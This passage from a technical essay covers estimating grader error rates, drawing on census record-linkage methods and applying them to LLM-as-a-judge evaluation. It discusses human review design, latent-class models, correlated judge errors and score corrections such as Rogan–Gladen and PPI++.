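The result is close to 1 if one candidate is almost certain, and 2 if two are equally likely. This would be useful for a grader that searches a catalogue with several entries of the same name, but not for one that compares each answer with a single reference.

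Lam and colleagues tested the design on 50,000 records of historical people whose true matches were known. Software found 478,307 candidate pairs, about 48% of them true matches. The researchers divided the pairs by match probability, ambiguity, pattern of agreement and gender, and ran each version of the design five times.

| Design | Pairs reviewed | Share of all pairs | Average error in the match rate | Largest error |
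|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 109,479 | 22.9% | 4.24 points | 4.28 points |
| Reduced budget | 34,263 | 7.2% | 9.32 points | 9.36 points |

Lam and colleagues call the baseline estimates accurate and attribute the larger error to fewer reviews. But the error hardly changed between runs, even though each run drew a new sample, which suggests bias rather than sampling noise. Noise should also be very small with samples this large. A simple random sample would typically miss the true rate by about 0.1 points at the larger size and 0.2 at the smaller.

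The errors were also nearly all in the same direction. In the band with the lowest match probabilities, only 0.17% of pairs were true matches, but the reduced design was off by an average of 3.53 points, so its estimates must have been too high. Weighted by band size, the errors in the ten bands average 9.4 points, almost the same as the overall error. If the estimates had been too high in some large bands and too low in others, the errors would have partly cancelled and the overall error would have been smaller.

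The test assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, and in that case the paper's weighted formula should not produce this bias. The calculation may have combined the reviewed pairs in each band without weighting them, which could bias the estimates because the design deliberately oversamples small and ambiguous strata. The published results can't confirm this. Until someone finds the cause, the results are poor evidence about how many pairs people need to review. They still show why researchers should test a sampling plan on data with known answers and check whether repeated estimates centre on the true value.

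### When reviewers make mistakes

As ONS expected, its clerical matchers made most of the errors. Clerical matches made up 5% of all matches but contained an estimated 146 of the 167 false ones. Software might not have done better on those pairs, which were the harder ones, but the result shows that human labels can't be assumed to be correct.

Even rare reviewer mistakes can distort an estimate when nearly all the answers under review are wrong. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 1% of wrong answers. Among the 1,882 wrong answers that the invented grader rejected, this would add about 19 false missed matches to the six real ones. The grader's estimated sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 69%. A second person should therefore check every apparent missed match before it counts, which takes little time because there are so few.

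Double review also helps with ordinary slips. If two reviewers are each wrong 5% of the time and a third settles their disagreements with the same error rate, the final verdict is wrong only 0.7% of the time. The third reviewer is needed for about one pair of answers in ten. These figures hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. A majority vote doesn't help if all three make the same mistake because of a misleading name.

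In the Lao study, the three reviewers found 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 matching records, all more than the 3,191 in their final consensus. A study that used only the first reviewer would have counted at least 218 records as matches that the group rejected.

Reviewers can disagree about individual pairs and still produce similar estimates of overall accuracy. In *A Simple Sampling Method for Estimating the Accuracy of Large Scale Record Linkage Projects* (2018), seven people reviewed pairs sampled from every level of match score, including those too low to be accepted. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.601), but their estimates of precision and recall were very consistent. One reviewer per answer may therefore be enough to estimate a grader's error rate, but correcting individual verdicts requires more care.

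In *Measuring the Quality of a Probabilistic Linkage through Clerical-Reviews*, Abeysundera, Akpoué and colleagues go further and estimate how often the reviewers are wrong. Several people review the same pairs independently, and a statistical model is used to estimate their error rates from their pattern of agreement.

Working conditions may also affect accuracy. ONS researchers watched five matchers for a full day and saw signs of boredom after half an hour and of tiredness after lunch. They recommended a break every 90 minutes in the morning and every hour in the afternoon. The test was small and didn't measure accuracy, so these intervals are only a rough guide.

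Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, recommend that studies report how they trained reviewers, how often the reviewers agreed and how they resolved disputes. They also recommend describing the reviewers' cultural backgrounds, because naming customs differ. A reviewer who doesn't know that Hungarian puts the surname first, for example, may reject a correct answer.

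### Hiding the grader's verdict

Human reviewers, like some LLM judges, may go along with an earlier verdict if they can see it. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study of health records in Rio de Janeiro, two new reviewers checked samples of pairs but could see the status already assigned to each one. A supervisor made the final decision only when there was disagreement. If a reviewer went along with a wrong status, the supervisor might never see the pair, and the study would underestimate its error rate.

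It is safer to show reviewers only the question, the reference, the candidate answer and any supporting documents. The form should hide the judge's verdict and the match score. It should also hide the name of the model that wrote the answer, since a reviewer may judge a well-known model more leniently.

If reviewers know that a batch contains only rejected answers, they can infer the verdict even when it is hidden. Researchers can mix accepted and rejected answers in random order and include some clear cases among the doubtful ones. The clear cases also reveal reviewers who are careless or have misunderstood the rules. Reviewers who want to see the grader's explanation can record their own verdict first and any later change separately.

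### Finding missed matches independently

A reviewer can find a missed match only if they see the right pair. At ONS's last matching stage, software listed up to 15 census records for each remaining person in the survey. The match could be missing from the list, or the reviewer could overlook it. Rechecking the same list would catch only overlooked matches, so reviewers measuring missed matches searched the whole census instead. This was the slowest kind of review, so ONS used it only on a sample.

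ONS also checked the result with a different method, linking the census and the survey through NHS numbers for a group of people with particular birthdays. The original process had missed only three of the 5,528 matches this produced. That implies a recall of 99.95%, almost the same as the 99.96% estimated from the clerical search. In Scotland, however, quality checks on the 2022 census found more matches among records that had stayed unlinked after clerical review. Scotland's Census then added steps, including a search for unlinked people in households that were likely to match.

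The Lao study shows how a shared search method can hide errors. Its reviewers looked for duplicates only among records with the same date of birth, sex and village, and the matching software compared only records with the same date of birth and village. If a clerk had entered the wrong birth date for a child, neither would have found the duplicate. The software's reported recall of 90% therefore leaves out some of the hardest cases. Ravikumar discarded a round of catalogue labels because of a similar problem.

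Researchers need a way to find doubtful rejections that doesn't depend only on the judge under test, because that judge can't pick out an alias it has never learned. A search based on spelling will also miss most aliases. Researchers can combine methods such as spelling similarity, a judge from another developer and a Wikidata search for the candidate answer, and send every answer that any of them flags to a reviewer. They still need to check a random sample of the rest, because some aliases will get past all three methods.

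## Estimating error rates with few or no human labels

Labelling takes time and money, so statisticians have looked for ways to estimate linkage errors without labels, or with labels left over from an earlier project. Each method replaces new labels with an assumption, and its estimates can be badly wrong if that assumption is false.

### Adding up match probabilities

An accurate match probability is also a forecast of errors. Among 100 accepted pairs with a probability of 0.95, about five should be false matches. Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, proposes using this for Canada's National Register of Electors, which Elections Canada updates from other government files. If P is the probability that a pair matches, then

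expected false matches = the sum of (1 − P) over all accepted pairs

expected missed matches = the sum of P over all rejected pairs

Block calculates P from dates of birth. The method takes a group of pairs that agree equally well on everything else, such as pairs with similar names but different addresses. Let r be the share of the group that agrees on date of birth, p the share of true matches that do, and q the share of non-matches that do. For the pairs that agree,

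P = p(r − q) / (r(p − q))

A check of 49,000 records put p at 98.77%. For a typical birthday, 9 July 1963, q is about 0.01%. Suppose a group contains 100,000 pairs, of which 30 agree on date of birth. About ten of those would be false matches that agree by chance, leaving about 20 true matches, so P is 0.67.

The calculation assumes that unrelated people share a birthday only by chance, whatever their names. This isn't quite true, because first names go in and out of fashion, so two people with the same name are more likely to be close in age. Block also sets P to zero for pairs that agree poorly, so the forecast leaves out any missed matches among them. When the paper appeared, Block had not yet tested the forecasts.

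Most linkage software calculates P from match weights, which usually rely on the fields being independent. This may not hold among non-matches, where people who share a first name are more likely to share a surname because names vary by ethnicity (Resnick, 2017).

The test data from Lam and colleagues show how far off such forecasts can be. The table groups their candidate pairs into bands by the software's estimate of P.

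| Band | Pairs | Mean P | True match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 187,559 | 0.00 | 5% |
| 5 | 47,801 | 0.00 | 27% |
| 6 | 53,107 | 0.02 | 71% |
| 7 | 52,566 | 0.15 | 73% |
| 8 | 46,281 | 0.71 | 89% |
| 9 | 45,819 | 0.98 | 98% |
| 10 | 45,182 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

If the software accepted the top three bands, the sums would predict about 9,000 missed matches and a sensitivity of 93%, but the true figures would be about 98,000 and 57%. A wrong prior can't fully explain this error, because correcting it would multiply the odds by the same number in every band. The odds in band 6 would have to be multiplied by about 120, while those in band 9 are almost right already.

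Lam and colleagues did not assume that the probabilities were accurate and used them only to group pairs and plan the review. The true match rate rises from band to band, so the probabilities are useful for ranking pairs. But inaccurate probabilities can still make the planned sample too small. For a stratum like band 6, their sample-size formula would use its minimum guess of 5% instead of 71%, and the margin of error would be about twice as wide as intended.

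In the census of England and Wales, by contrast, the scores were too confident, so no standard correction will work for every project. A standard correction won't work for an LLM judge's stated confidence either, so researchers would have to compare it with labels before adding it up.

### Fitting two curves to the scores

Scores that are inaccurate as probabilities may still form two groups, a high one for true matches and a low one for false matches. Belin, in *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques*, used this to estimate false match rates in US test censuses. The existing method, which set its cut-offs by assuming that fields were independent, worked badly. In Los Angeles, the false match rate was 6.0% when 1% was requested and 2.2% when 0.001% was requested. The requested and actual rates should differ somewhat anyway, because the requested rate is Fellegi and Sunter's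 limit, a share of all non-matching pairs, whereas Belin counted false matches as a share of accepted pairs.

Belin's alternative borrows labels from an earlier linkage:

1. Find a transformation that makes the earlier scores of true and false matches each follow roughly a bell curve, and note the ratio of the two curves' variances.
2. Apply the transformation to the new, unlabelled scores.
3. Fit two bell curves to them with the same ratio of variances. Expectation–maximisation finds the curves and λ, the share of pairs that belong to the false-match curve.
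4. For each cut-off c, calculate

false match rate = λF(c) / (λF(c) + (1 − λ)T(c))

Here F(c) and T(c) are the shares of the false-match and true-match curves that lie above c. Without a fixed ratio of variances, the fit could shrink one curve onto a single pair. The method assumes that the shapes of the curves carry over from one project to the next.

Belin used labelled data from Los Angeles to predict errors in St Louis, and then the reverse. The table shows some of the results.

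| City | Share of survey records matched | Predicted false match rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Louis | 63.3% | 0.43% | 0.13% |
| St Louis | 71.4% | 0.95% | 0.76% |
| St Louis | 73.5% | 1.96% | 1.91% |
| St Louis | 75.2% | 5.39% | 3.75% |
| Los Angeles | 61.3% | 2.09% | 0.22% |
| Los Angeles | 73.5% | 3.30% | 0.77% |
| Los Angeles | 76.0% | 5.19% | 1.55% |

The predictions for St Louis were good around the cut-offs that a census would use, but those for Los Angeles were three to ten times too high. All the predictions erred on the side of caution, though Belin warns that this is not guaranteed.

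Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, later published the approach as a general strategy. According to Haque and Mengersen (2020), in *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage*, Winkler noted that it performs well when the two curves are well separated, and it also needs good training data. The method in Winkler's *Automatically Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rates* (2007) needs no training data if the true matches are reasonably well separated from the other pairs. Winkler concludes there that estimating both false and missed matches without training data is probably impossible in general.

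Missed matches would be the main difficulty for an answer grader too. If the grader fails to match "Samuel Clemens" to "Mark Twain", it gives a correct answer a low score, and no curve fitted to the scores can separate that answer from the wrong ones. Curve fitting also can't be used with a judge that returns only a letter, because there are no scores to fit.

### Counting the links per record

Some linkage software can link one record to several others, and the number of links can then help identify errors. Suppose researchers link a survey to a complete census without duplicates, so that every survey record has exactly one true match. A record with no links must have a missed match, and a record with two links must have at least one false match.

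Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, build on a model that turns these counts into error rates. The software finds the true link with probability s, its sensitivity, and each record also gets a random number of false links, λ on average. For a large census,

average number of links = s + λ

variance of the number of links = s(1 − s) + λ

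Subtracting the variance from the average leaves s², so the share of true links can be estimated without anyone reviewing pairs. If the average is 1.05 and the variance is 0.1475, then s is 0.95 and λ is 0.10, and about 90% of the links (0.95/1.05) are true.

This simple version assumes that all records get false links at the same rate. Suppose half the records have rare names and no false links, while the other half have common names and an average of one false link each. The formula would give a sensitivity of 81% when the true value is 95%. Dasylva and colleagues avoid this by fitting several classes of record, each with its own s and λ. They also extend the model to two incomplete files. Unlike match weights, the model doesn't need independent fields, but the decision to link two records must not depend on any other record. This rules out software that allows each record only one link.

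An ordinary answer grader compares each answer with one reference, so there are never several links to count. The method might suit a catalogue search like Ravikumar's, but there a title with no links could be either invented or a real one that the search missed. One of Dasylva and colleagues' solutions is to set the linking criteria loosely enough that the software finds nearly every true match, but researchers would need some labels to check whether it had.

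### Simulating errors

Researchers can also add errors to data and see what the linkage method does with them. Haque, Mengersen and Stern (2019), in *Assessing the accuracy of record linkages*, present a method called MaCSim, which starts from two files that someone has already linked. For every pair of records and every field, it notes whether the values agree, disagree or are missing. It then changes these results at random, many times over:

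1. It picks a record and a field, and may switch the result for that record and its true partner from "agree" to "disagree" or back. This imitates a new typing error or a correction.
2. It updates the record's results with all the other records. For example, if the record's surname has changed, records that shared the old surname no longer agree with it.
3. After many such changes, the software links the simulated data again.

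The switching probabilities keep the overall agreement rates, m and u, the same as in the original files. MaCSim measures accuracy as the share of simulations in which a record gets the same link as it did originally. Haque and Mengersen extended the method to count close values as agreement, with a separate tolerance for each field, and tested it on synthetic data from the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

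MaCSim measures how stable the links are, not how often they are right. If the software makes the same false match before and after the simulation, MaCSim counts that as a success. It also assumes the true partners are known, so it needs a reliable linkage of similar files to start from. *A case study in record linkage* (2005) introduced an earlier simulation method, partly because the existing ways of estimating errors could give different results.

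The equivalent for an answer grader is to generate misspellings and near misses whose correct verdicts are known in advance. Finding weaknesses this way takes little effort, but it tests only the variations someone thought to generate. Prepared pairs can also be easier to grade than real answers, as in *KoAGE*.

### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Medical researchers often evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test to check them against. They use *latent-class models*, which infer each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. The classic version, by Hui and Walter, needs two tests and two populations. In answer grading, the tests would be two graders, and the populations could be answers from a strong model and a weak one.

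Let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the first grader's sensitivity and specificity, Se₂ and Sp₂ the second's, and π the base rate among one model's answers. Then

share both accept = Se₁Se₂π + (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − π)

share only grader 1 accepts = Se₁(1 − Se₂)π + (1 − Sp₁)Sp₂(1 − π)

share only grader 2 accepts = (1 − Se₁)Se₂π + Sp₁(1 − Sp₂)(1 − π)

The share that both reject is whatever remains, so it adds no information. One model's answers therefore give three equations with five unknowns, too few to solve. A second model's answers add three equations but only one unknown, that model's base rate, which makes six of each. A third brings the totals to nine equations and seven unknowns. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* gives the same count for two coronavirus tests in three populations.

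*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the assumptions:

- the base rates differ between the populations;
- each test is equally accurate in all of them;
- the tests' errors are independent once the true status is fixed.

The graders must also be better than chance, because swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the verdicts equally well. Precise estimates can take a lot of data. For a test of bovine tuberculosis, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

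LLM judges are probably not equally accurate across the models they grade. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* were more lenient with the strongest models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. Some judges also favoured models from their own developer.

The independence assumption causes even more trouble. Suppose two judges each have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the true base rates are 70% and 30%. The table shows the model's estimates from unlimited data if the judges' errors were correlated.

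| Correlation between errors | Judges disagree on | Inferred sensitivity and specificity | Inferred base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 90.0% | 70.0% and 30.0% |
| 0.36 | 11.5% | 93.9% | 68.2% and 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 95.3% | 67.7% and 32.3% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 66.0% and 34.0% |

Judges that err together disagree less, so the model overestimates their accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, it detects fewer than half of their errors. At a correlation of 1, it estimates that they make no errors, and the inferred base rates are the judges' uncorrected acceptance rates. The wrong estimates fit the verdicts exactly in every row, and they would still fit if a third model's answers were added, so a test of fit would not reveal the problem.

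Researchers can add terms for shared errors, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. With two graders and two populations, there are then eight unknowns but only six equations. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, explain that such a model has no unique solution. Adding a third population gives nine unknowns and nine equations, but many combinations of values would still fit the example above.

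More graders allow more complex statistical models, but *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* advises that researchers should ideally use knowledge of how the tests work to specify which ones err together. Few people have this knowledge about commercial language models. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but it was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect.

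*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of error counts that is logically consistent with the judges' verdicts, without assuming that their errors are independent. When two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 18% of answers, their error rates add up to at least 18%, so they can't both be 95% accurate. But agreement never proves that they are right, because the consistent sets always include some in which both judges are wrong about the same answers.

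### How often judges err together

Evidence from 2026 suggests that judges often make the same errors. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, shared about two-thirds of their errors even though they come from different developers.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three LLM judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. One test used HealthBench, in which graders decide whether a chatbot's reply to a health question meets a written criterion and doctors supply the correct verdicts. Jev made 92 errors, and 55.8% of the LLM judges' verdicts on those items repeated the error. If the errors were independent, the expected rate would be 27.5%, estimated from how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other replies with the same criterion and the same correct verdict.

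The overlap was greater for 12 errors that Jev made with high confidence. The judges repeated these errors in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10. Some shared "errors" may reflect debatable human labels, but the doctors had been unanimous on 11 of these 12.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and 100 people had labelled each item. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

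effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent judges, and at that correlation a panel of any size would be worth at most 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using a latent-class method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when these methods had access to the correct answers. People disagree on many of the items, which may exaggerate the overlap in the judges' errors.

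*SynthAVE* (2026) found a similar pattern in labels for online shopping. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from another developer adds more information than giving the same model a new prompt.

None of these studies tested name matching alone. Judges probably miss many of the same name matches too, because an alias that is rare in one model's training data is likely to be rare in another's.

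### Where a few labels are still needed

None of the five methods can replace labels for a grader of short answers. In record linkage, link counts can replace labels when one file is complete and the software judges each pair separately. Belin's method reuses old labels, which can reduce the need for new ones when an organisation repeats a similar linkage. Simulation needs known matches. Summed probabilities and latent-class models can run without labels, but their output doesn't show whether the estimates are right.

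Match probabilities and disagreements between judges are more useful for choosing which answers people should label. In *CulturalRiddles*, two people disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of the cases where the judges disagreed, 8.4 times the rate in cases where the judges agreed. Answers on which the judges disagree should therefore get a second reviewer.

People need to label a random sample of the answers on which the judges agree, because that is where shared errors are. Even a small sample can expose a bad estimate. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the judges agree on 91% of answers, and 6% of those shared verdicts are wrong. The latent-class model would estimate 0.2%. If people labelled 100 of the shared verdicts at random, they would expect to find about six errors, with only a 0.2% chance of finding none.

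## Correcting a reported score and comparing models

Once people have measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity, researchers can use them to estimate the true score. The first section gave the equation for the reported rate:

reported rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the base rate gives

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + J × base rate

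Here J is *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is the number of points by which the reported rate rises when the base rate rises by one point. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of 0, and its reported rate says nothing about the model. Solving for the base rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

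corrected score = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / J

The invented grader from the first section reported 5.6%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.970, so J is 0.87. The corrected score is 0.026/0.87, or 3.0%, which is the true score. The result is exact only because both error rates come from the same 2,000 answers. Normally they come from a smaller labelled sample and are slightly wrong, and small errors in specificity matter a lot:

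| Specificity used | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 4.1% |
| 0.970 (true value) | 3.0% |
| 0.96 | 1.9% |
| 0.94 | −0.5% |

Errors in sensitivity matter much less here. Using a sensitivity of 0.80 instead of 0.90 gives a corrected score of 3.4%. At a base rate of 3%, a one-point error in specificity moves the result 32 times as far as the same error in sensitivity. This ratio is (1 − base rate)/base rate, so for a model that is right 97% of the time, an error in sensitivity matters 32 times as much as the same error in specificity.

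A negative result means that the grader accepted fewer answers than its estimated false matches alone would produce. Most of Ravikumar's corrected MovieLens rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a judge looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one batch where people confirmed 23 defects. When a judge flags nothing, the estimator gives zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates are.

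The formula's input must also be the share of answers that the grader accepts. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) applied it to judges' accuracy instead, and 30 of 35 corrected values exceeded 100%. The values cluster so high because the formula returns (0.9 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or exactly 100%, for a judge that is 90% accurate on both kinds of item.

### A correction that rests on three errors

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) used the estimator on a task similar to answer matching, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two criticisms of a scientific paper made the same point. In a labelled sample of 164 pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 matches and rejected 91 of 94 non-matches, so J was 0.84.

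Among pairs of criticisms from different human reviewers, the judge labeled 6.0% as the same. The correction lowered this to 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.0% to 7.7%. For reviewers built on different AI models, the correction raised the rate from 20.7% to 20.9%. The human rate fell by nearly half because the judge's estimated false matches could account for about half of it, and that estimate is based on only three errors.

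The labelled sample may also have been too hard. Of its 94 non-matches, 27 were near misses that criticised the same part of a paper for different reasons. The judge classified only about 9% of the non-matches between human reviewers as near misses. If all three false matches were near misses, the judge's specificity on the human pairs would be about 99%, and the corrected rate would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%. The sample also contained no human–human pairs, and Kim and colleagues call the assumption that its error rates apply to such pairs plausible but untested.

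The same problem arises with an answer grader if people label mostly doubtful names. Researchers then have to weight the labels, as described in the section on choosing verdicts to check, before calculating sensitivity and specificity.

### The interval and the choice of labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval for the corrected score. (Chungpa Lee, who led this work, is not the Lee of the earlier studies on alias lists and swapped references.) Their variance has one term for each quantity that researchers estimate:

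variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the reported rate among n graded answers and π is the corrected score. Sp is the specificity, measured on m₀ wrong answers, and Se is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ correct ones. The 95% interval is roughly π ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. The full version adds one or two imaginary successes and failures to each rate, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples.

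Suppose people label another 500 of the model's answers, chosen at random, and find about 15 correct and 485 wrong. The corrected score is 3.0%, plus or minus 2.1 points. About 64% of the variance comes from estimating specificity, 6% from estimating sensitivity and 30% from the 2,000 verdicts. Running the judge on more answers could therefore remove at most about 30% of the variance.

In simulations with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' interval contained the true score about 95% of the time. An interval around the raw score almost never did, except when the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

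They also propose a way to divide the labels between wrong and correct answers:

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

A pilot sample, such as ten answers of each kind, gives rough error rates to use in this formula. In the invented example the ratio is about 9, so 500 labels would be split into roughly 451 for wrong answers and 49 for correct ones. The margin would then be 2.1 points, compared with 2.6 for an even split.

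Nobody knows which answers are correct until people label them, so at a base rate of 3%, finding 49 correct answers by random sampling would take about 1,600 labels. Searching only the answers the grader accepted would be quicker, but the estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, because the search would miss any correct answers the grader rejected. A random sample of 500 gives the same margin as the formula's split, so there is little reason to use the split here. The formula is more useful when correct and incorrect answers are both easy to find.

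### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects a score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In this setting it takes the raw score and subtracts the net bias that people measured on a labelled sample. *PPI++* (2023) adds a tuning parameter, λ, that controls how much the grader's verdicts count:

estimate = people's rate on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's rate on the unlabelled answers − grader's rate on the labelled sample)

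The second part adjusts for luck in choosing the sample. If the grader accepts a larger share of the unlabelled answers than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little harder than average, so the estimate goes up.

Suppose people accept 14 of the 500 labelled answers (2.8%) and the grader accepts 25 of them (5.0%). The grader accepts 5.6% of the 2,000 unlabelled answers. With λ at 0, the estimate ignores the grader and stays at 2.8%. With λ at 1, it is ordinary PPI and gives 3.4%. The best value is in between. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that for yes-or-no verdicts it equals

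λ = share of answers that are unlabelled × (share of accepted answers that are correct − share of rejected answers that are correct)

In the example, 80% of the answers are unlabelled, 48% of the accepted answers are correct, and almost none of the rejected ones are. So λ is about 0.38 and the estimate is 3.0%. If the grader were uninformative, the two shares in brackets would be equal, λ would be 0, and the estimate would use only the human labels. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would instead divide by a J close to zero.

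The table shows approximate 95% margins for the invented grader, with 500 random labels and 2,000 unlabelled answers. The last column is for a hypothetical, easier benchmark on which the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Method | Base rate 3% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.5 points | ±4.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.1 | ±3.5 |
| PPI | ±1.8 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ | ±1.2 | ±2.7 |

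On the hard benchmark, both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI do worse than ignoring the grader. Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats human labels alone, assuming that the judge can grade unlimited answers. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the correction does better only if the true score is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough for the correction to do better. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

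### How the estimators compare in tests

Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, PPI++ has a smaller variance than PPI, and PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. Two other methods match PPI++'s large-sample variance. One, *maximum likelihood*, fits the true score and both error rates together. The other adjusts each verdict by how often answers with that verdict turn out to be correct.

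Their simulations used 2,000 answers, of which people had labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those of PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

They then used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted the human votes, and the methods could see only a random 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pairing. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals had these average widths:

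| Method | Width of interval | Contained the true win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ and the two methods that tie with it | 27–30 points | about 90% of the time |
| PPI | 35–44 points | slightly more often |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 points | always |

An interval that covers most of the range from 0% to 100% is useless in practice. But Rogan–Gladen would work better for name matching than it did in this test, because J was only 0.14 to 0.46 here. Predicting which reply a person prefers is much harder than comparing an answer with a reference. The figures in earlier sections give a J of 0.82 for the judge of answers about statutes and 0.77 for Ravikumar's judge of catalogue titles, though only 0.56 on the Amazon items.

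With very few labels, it may help to limit the error rates that the estimate can assign to the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses maximum likelihood but keeps both error rates within ranges that the labels make plausible. On two datasets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++. Fitting separate error rates for answers on which the judge was more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. The limits can add a bias that more data won't remove, so the advantage should shrink as labels accumulate.

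One clear advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that its labels can come from a set of answers with a different base rate from the benchmark. Suppose people had labelled a set in which half the answers were correct. The invented grader would accept 46.5% of these, a net bias of −3.5 points. PPI would subtract that bias from the raw score of 5.6% on the hard benchmark, giving 9.1%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 3.0%, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same on both sets.

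None of the methods can correct mistakes in the human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when labels contain mistakes, researchers measure agreement with the annotator, not with the truth. If reviewers accepted 1% of wrong answers, the corrected scores would centre on about 4.0% instead of 3.0%, and more labels of the same quality wouldn't remove the error.

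### Using one model's error rates for another

A single measurement of a judge's sensitivity and specificity is safe to use for every model on a leaderboard only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's answers.

Suppose models A and B both know 3% of the answers, but B more often uses spellings that the grader fails to recognise. The grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.70 for B, and its specificity is the same for both. The raw scores are 5.6% for A and 5.0% for B. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 3.0% and 2.3%, so the false gap grows from 0.6 points to 0.7. A shared correction always divides the raw gap by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This restores a real gap to its true size, but it also enlarges a false one.

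Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the size of the error when B's score is corrected with A's rates:

error = [B's true score × (B's sensitivity − A's) − (1 − B's true score) × (B's specificity − A's)] / A's J

The same spelling problem would cost B 16 points if both models knew 70% of the answers. On the hard benchmark, a difference in specificity would matter more. If B's wrong answers were slightly more convincing and specificity fell from 0.97 to 0.96 for B, the shared correction would raise B's score by 1.1 points, which is more than B loses from the 20-point drop in sensitivity.

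PPI++ doesn't get around this. Fiedler shows that with labels borrowed from another model, PPI++ is unbiased only if λ is 1/J, which makes its formula identical to Rogan–Gladen.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler first simulated two models with a true gap of five points. J was 0.3 for one model and the same or higher for the other. The bias of the shared correction grew with the difference in J. By the time the difference reached 0.3, the corrected gap was further from the true gap than the raw gap was, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Intervals from PPI++ with labels from each model contained the true gap close to the intended 95% of the time.

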